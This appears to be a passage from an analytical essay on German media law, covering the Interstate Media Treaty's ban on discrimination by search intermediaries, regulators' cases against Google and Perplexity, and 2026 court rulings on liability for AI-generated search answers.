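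They objected mainly to the ban on discrimination. Search results also include businesses and private sites, and a rule that favours journalism pushes these down the rankings. If a search engine had to show a range of media reports on events in Oman, for example, travel agencies that specialise in the country might drop off the first page. Users also want different treatment for different needs, and Schulz and Dreyer regard personalisation as an expression of users' freedom of information. The Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Courageous Step, Further Discussions Necessary*, an English summary of the comments, describes such general bans as ranging "from demanding to problematic".

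They also doubted that the ban would work in practice. Under the draft, a company discriminated if it knowingly and deliberately departed from its general rules. The company had to explain these rules in language that ordinary users understand, and regulators had to use the same explanation to detect departures from a very complex system. This doubt also applies to the 2016 proposal, because maxims in ordinary language are even less exact than ranking criteria. The problem is partly reduced there because an officer who can look inside the system does the checking.

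Schulz and Dreyer's most basic worry was that the state would gain a say in how content is ranked. A regulator can establish objectively whether a cable company has refused to carry a channel. But to decide whether a ranking discriminates by content, it has to know what a correct ranking would look like, and Schulz and Dreyer think society must settle this without the state. They feared that rules against such discrimination could one day allow the state to regulate media according to their political views.

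The states kept the ban and the threshold but dropped the test of intention. The final wording only partly addresses the worry about the state. A regulator can identify a systematic departure from published criteria mainly by comparing them with the company's conduct, but deciding whether the criteria themselves unfairly hinder some offerings requires the kind of judgment that Schulz and Dreyer did not want regulators to make.

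Other experts were less critical of the draft. The Mainzer Medieninstitut, a media law institute, argued for restraint in regulating media diversity and found that the draft largely met this standard. It approved of the states' decision to mostly avoid bans and break-ups and to put users' autonomy first.

Schulz and Dreyer wanted the states to go further on one subject, the rules against prevailing opinion power. The draft recognised that intermediaries can influence opinion but left these rules tied to television. They called this inconsistent and warned that continued inaction might fall short of the minimum protection the constitution requires. The states have still not fixed this. In June 2026 their heads of government approved a draft amendment to the treaty, which they plan to sign by January 2027 and bring into force on 1 August 2027. According to the Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein's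 *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026), the amendment leaves the reform of media concentration law for later.

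## How regulators and courts have applied the rules, from search rankings to AI answers

The first case under the treaty's ban on discrimination began less than six weeks after the treaty came into force. On 17 December 2020, the media authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein (MA HSH) opened proceedings over an arrangement between Google and the Federal Health Ministry (Etteldorf, 2021, *State media authority initiates proceedings against Google*). Google gave the ministry's health portal, gesund.bund.de, special prominence in its German search results from 10 November 2020 to 10 February 2021.

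On 15 June 2021, the Commission for Licensing and Supervision (ZAK), through which the 14 state media authorities decide nationwide cases, found that Google had unfairly discriminated against other providers of journalistic content. According to *ZAK objects to cooperation between Google and German Health Ministry* (Ukrow, 2021), the ZAK also upheld a complaint by the publisher of the health site apotheken-umschau.de. The ZAK did not need to prohibit anything, because a decision under competition law had ended the arrangement four months earlier.

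The case resembles the example of a news site moved up the rankings by hand, but the ministry had announced the arrangement publicly, so rival publishers knew what to complain about. It therefore offers little evidence on whether regulators could find a hidden preference. It is also the reverse of what Schulz and Dreyer worried about with state influence on rankings. The ministry had obtained a privileged position without any help from the anti-discrimination rules, and regulators independent of the government used those rules to object.

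On the same day, the ZAK rejected four complaints from regional publishers about Google News Showcase, a service that displays articles only from participating publishers. The four publishers feared that Google would build Showcase into its search engine, giving participants an unfair advantage. The ZAK rejected the complaints mainly because the publishers had apparently never tried to join Showcase. It also saw strong arguments for treating Showcase as a media platform, to which other rules apply.

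A small publisher that did try to join had more success. Google had refused it because too few people read its site, and in March 2024 the ZAK held that the refusal broke the ban on discrimination by intermediaries. Etteldorf (2024) explains in *La ZAK prend des mesures de fond* that the ZAK did not accept low reach as an objective reason, because small and new publishers would then have no realistic chance of admission, although they depend most on intermediaries to find readers. The ZAK gave Google three months to submit revised criteria before making a final decision.

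These were criteria for admission to Showcase, so the case concerned selection, not the sorting of general search results. The ZAK objected to the criteria themselves, as the treaty allows. Under Schulz and Dankert's declaration duty, Google could probably have kept a minimum reach requirement if it had stated it openly.

### Can German rules bind a company in Dublin?

Google runs its European search business from Ireland and disputes that German media regulators have authority over it. When two state media authorities opened proceedings over AI answers in January 2026, Google referred them to the European Commission and the Irish data protection authority, according to heise's *AI Overviews*. MA HSH's *Jahresbericht 2024* has a chapter on a similar dispute, over whether national or European law governs the transparency information that Meta must provide.

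Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, an online service mainly has to follow the law of the member state where it is established. Another state may restrict the service only for certain reasons, such as public health or consumer protection, and only through measures against a particular service. In November 2023 the European Court of Justice applied this rule strictly when Google, Meta and TikTok, as services established in Ireland, challenged an Austrian law on communication platforms. It held that a member state may not impose general and abstract duties on a whole category of services established elsewhere in the EU.

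Sections 93 and 94 of the Interstate Media Treaty look very much like such duties, so the judgment is a serious problem for the German regulators. Their best counterargument relies on another clause of the directive, which allows national measures to protect pluralism if they respect EU law.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation on online platforms and search engines, further limits the treaty. Member states may not add their own requirements on matters the DSA already covers, but they may apply national laws that serve other public interests. German regulators can argue that media diversity is such an interest. But the DSA itself requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to media pluralism, and the more fully it protects pluralism, the less the treaty can add.

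The DSA also meets some of the wishes that Schulz and Dankert expressed in 2016, at least for services with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU:

- **Research:** Approved researchers can demand internal data to study systemic risks. The DSA does not generally exempt them from other laws when they test a service with invented profiles, which was the problem Schulz and Dankert had raised.
- **An internal officer:** Companies must have a compliance officer who is independent of day-to-day operations and reports directly to top management. This officer checks compliance with the DSA, not with maxims that the company has declared.
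- **Complaints:** Users of online platforms can complain when a company removes their content or makes it less visible for breaking the law or the platform's terms. This does not cover an ordinary low ranking in a search engine.

The DSA does not require companies to declare a political or religious leaning, which was central to the 2016 proposal.

### Whose content is an AI answer?

In the 2011 scheme by Schulz, Dreyer and Hagemeier, a search company influences opinion directly, like a broadcaster, if it writes the answer itself, but remains an intermediary if its AI answer only passes on what other sites have written. This classification also affects liability, because EU law shields services that only transmit or store information for others.

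Law professors Oster and Busch (2026) conclude in *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* that AI answers are generally the provider's own content. They wrote this opinion for the state media authorities, which published it in June 2026 during their proceedings against Google and the AI search company Perplexity.

The conclusion is easiest to accept when the AI has invented a claim, since no other site has made it. Oster and Busch extend it to answers based on real sources, because the AI rewords, condenses and mixes them into a new text. They allow an exception if users can clearly see that the answer only reproduces other people's content.

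Providers are therefore liable for their AI answers under the general laws, like anyone else who publishes a text. The DSA's liability exemptions apply to information "provided by a user", and Oster and Busch argue that an answer generated by the company's own AI does not fit this wording. They think an AI search service could be classed as an online search engine under the DSA, but they find the DSA's categories inconsistent and see a gap in its rules for the answers themselves.

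The links in and around an answer are different because they lead to other people's content. Oster and Busch would subject them to the transparency rules for intermediaries and the ban on discrimination. A single results page would then fall under two sets of rules, one for the text and one for the links.

They also point out that the constitution protects the operators. An AI system has no fundamental rights, but a company that uses AI to communicate can in principle rely on freedom of communication and the freedom to do business. Any regulation therefore has to be proportionate.

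### The decisions on Google and Perplexity

On 14 July 2026 the ZAK applied the treaty to AI search services for the first time. According to Hartung in *Auch die KI hat ihre Grenzen*, MA HSH had prepared the case on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and the authority for Berlin and Brandenburg had prepared the one on Perplexity. The Perplexity decision covered the company's chatbot and an AI-based news feature, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission on Licensing and Supervision issued decision finding German media law applicable* (2026).

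The ZAK took the same two-part view as Oster and Busch. Its chairman, Thorsten Schmiege, said that "AI search engines and chatbots are content providers", and the ZAK concluded that the DSA's liability shield does not cover their answers. It also treated the services as media intermediaries, because their choice and placement of links affects whether users find journalism. The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law* lists the violations that it found:

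| | Google's AI Overviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Missing transparency information | Yes | Yes |
| No authorised representative in Germany | Not among the violations listed | Yes |
| Discrimination against journalistic content | Yes, because the summaries push links to it down the page | Not among the violations listed |

The companies had to remedy these violations immediately, although they had one month to appeal. In January, Google had denied that AI Overviews were causing publishers' clicks to fall and had disputed the regulators' authority. At a symposium in Hamburg three weeks before the decision, Google's representative Dennis Kaben called the company a responsible partner for journalists and publishers and spoke of developing joint solutions.

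The finding of discrimination goes further than those in the earlier cases. In those cases, Google favoured a ministry's portal in 2020 and shut small publishers out of Showcase. With AI Overviews, it places its own text above everyone else's links, which hinders both large and small publishers. This resembles the self-preferencing that competition law already restricts for the largest digital companies. Oster and Busch consider competition law important here but, like Schulz, do not think it can replace media law.

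Schulz and Dreyer's main objection to the ban on discrimination also applies to this finding. To say that a summary takes up too much of the page, the ZAK needs some idea of how a search page should look. Moving the links to a better position might not help publishers much either, since users rarely click on them. Google disputes the studies that show this but has not released its own data, according to The Decoder.

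Schmiege told Hartung that how a service uses AI determines whether it falls under the rules for intermediaries or those for content providers, so regulators have to examine each case.

### Two courts, four days apart

Shortly before the ZAK's decisions, regional courts in Munich and Berlin disagreed about AI Overviews. Neither case concerned the Interstate Media Treaty, but both courts had to decide whether a search company is responsible for text its AI has written.

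The Munich case began in January 2026 with a search for a publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI overview opened with "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publisher and its subsidiary to companies they had no connection with, and cited a law firm's article that mentioned neither of them. The publishers complained to Google by email and through its online form. Three weeks later, Google asked them for more information.

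On 28 May 2026 the Munich court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction against most of the statements. The court held that these statements were Google's own because the AI had evaluated the search results in its own words and structure and added claims that none of the linked pages contained.

Google relied on earlier rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, under which a search engine has to act only when someone points out an obvious violation. That court reasoned that a search company cannot check the whole web and that people could hardly use the internet without search engines. The Munich court thought neither reason applied, because Google can compare an overview with the pages on which it is based, and users can still find those pages without an overview. It added that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the linked sites had never made the false claims.

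The Munich court also rejected the argument that users can check the links and know that AI makes mistakes. German courts hold newspapers liable for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it, and the Munich court applied the same reasoning to the overview. It was willing to consider that a company might have to check an overview only after a complaint, but the publishers had complained. Google told The Decoder that it designs the overviews to reflect information that exists on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). It also announced an appeal (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026).

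On 1 June 2026 a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's application against a search company over AI answers about "Duftzwillinge", imitations of well-known perfumes (LG Berlin II, 2026). The answers named brand perfumes, listed imitations and linked to the sellers. The published judgment leaves out the defendant's name, but the two features it describes match Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The court found that the search company had not used the trade marks in its own commercial communication and did not compete with the perfume company.

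| Point of dispute | LG München I | LG Berlin II |
|---|---|---|
| How do users understand the text? | As a complete statement that they have little reason to check | As search results summarised in a new format |
| Who controls what it contains? | The company, because it alone can influence the AI and its algorithms | Mainly the websites, because the answer depends on what they have published |
| What difference do the links make? | They do not release the company from liability | They help users see that the content comes from others |

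The disagreement comes partly from trade mark law, where infringement depends on whether a company uses a sign in its own business communication. A company can write a text that mentions a brand without using it in this way. The facts also differed, since the AI invented connections in the Munich case but in the Berlin case summarised pages that actually compared the perfumes. The Berlin answers might even fall under Oster and Busch's exception for text that clearly only reproduces other people's content.

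Despite these differences, the rulings still partly conflict. LG Berlin II thought users would recognise a summary of other people's content even if the AI did not expressly refer to its sources. LG München I held Google responsible even for some claims that may have come from customer reviews, because the AI had reworded them. Higher courts will have to decide which view of the user is right. The Munich reasoning is more convincing where an answer contains a claim that its sources do not, since links cannot show readers where that claim came from.

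### Schulz's view of AI answers

In *Freedom of Expression in the Age of AI*, Schulz and Wiechert (2026) draw on the law on defamation and other harmful statements to analyse the first German rulings on automatically generated content, from search suggestions and rating systems to the output of language models. They find that courts still apply the traditional standards for human speech, but that operators are becoming liable more for making a statement possible, and so failing in duties of safety and control, than for the statement itself.

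The Munich judgment partly fits this description. The court took the traditional approach of calling the overview Google's own statement, but it also relied on the fact that Google had introduced the AI, could influence it and could check its output. These are reasons for a duty of control, and they would still apply if nobody could say whose statement the overview was.

Schulz and Wiechert argue that the rulings implicitly treat technical systems as capable of communicating. They ask whether legal categories made for people, such as opinion, expression and endorsement, are still adequate. The Munich court faced this problem when it classed some of the AI's claims as opinions but gave Google's freedom of opinion little weight, because the claims came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. The court therefore held Google liable like a speaker but gave it less protection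 than a human speaker would receive.

At the Hamburg symposium on 25 June 2026, which Schulz's institute organised with MA HSH and the city's chamber of commerce, Oster presented the finding that AI answers are generally the provider's own content. Schulz closed the event with three conclusions, which appear in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Where Search and AI Converge—and the Media Might Fall Silent* (2026). He called for models that explain how participants in the new information system interact and how information flows between them. He said that generative AI increasingly challenges legal categories such as the distinction between a company's own content and other people's. He also said that AI systems change within months, while research and legislation take much longer.

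Oster and Busch use that distinction to decide who is liable and which rules apply. Schulz leaves the classification open and questions whether the distinction still works. His approach gives regulators less to apply today, but duties of safety and control could let them avoid some of the argument over whose words an answer contains, much as the declaration duty lets them avoid measuring opinion power.

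### What the states plan to change

The states' heads of government approved the Digital Media Treaty, a pending amendment to the Interstate Media Treaty, on the day of the symposium. The Senat von Berlin's *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026), a notice to the city's parliament, describes the text as still open to editorial changes. Much of the draft adapts German law to the European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation that protects media freedom and diversity. The regulation applies directly, but the states have to adjust their own rules where it relies on national authorities or leaves the states a choice.

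According to the Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein, the draft would also regulate how media authorities use technical tools for supervision and give them discretion over which cases to take up. They could then concentrate on services with a large influence on opinion, such as AI search.

Oster and Busch want the states to go further and create a separate legal category for AI search engines. AI search providers would be responsible for their answers and would have to name and link their sources and disclose how they select and rank them. They could not discriminate against journalistic content and would have to make especially trustworthy providers easy to find. Regulators would no longer have to combine two sets of rules for one results page. But someone would have to decide which providers are especially trustworthy, and that decision would be close to the kind of state influence that Schulz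 and Dreyer warned against.

The states' plans for AI information systems, reported in September 2026, are separate from the Digital Media Treaty, so signing the treaty would not bring them into force.
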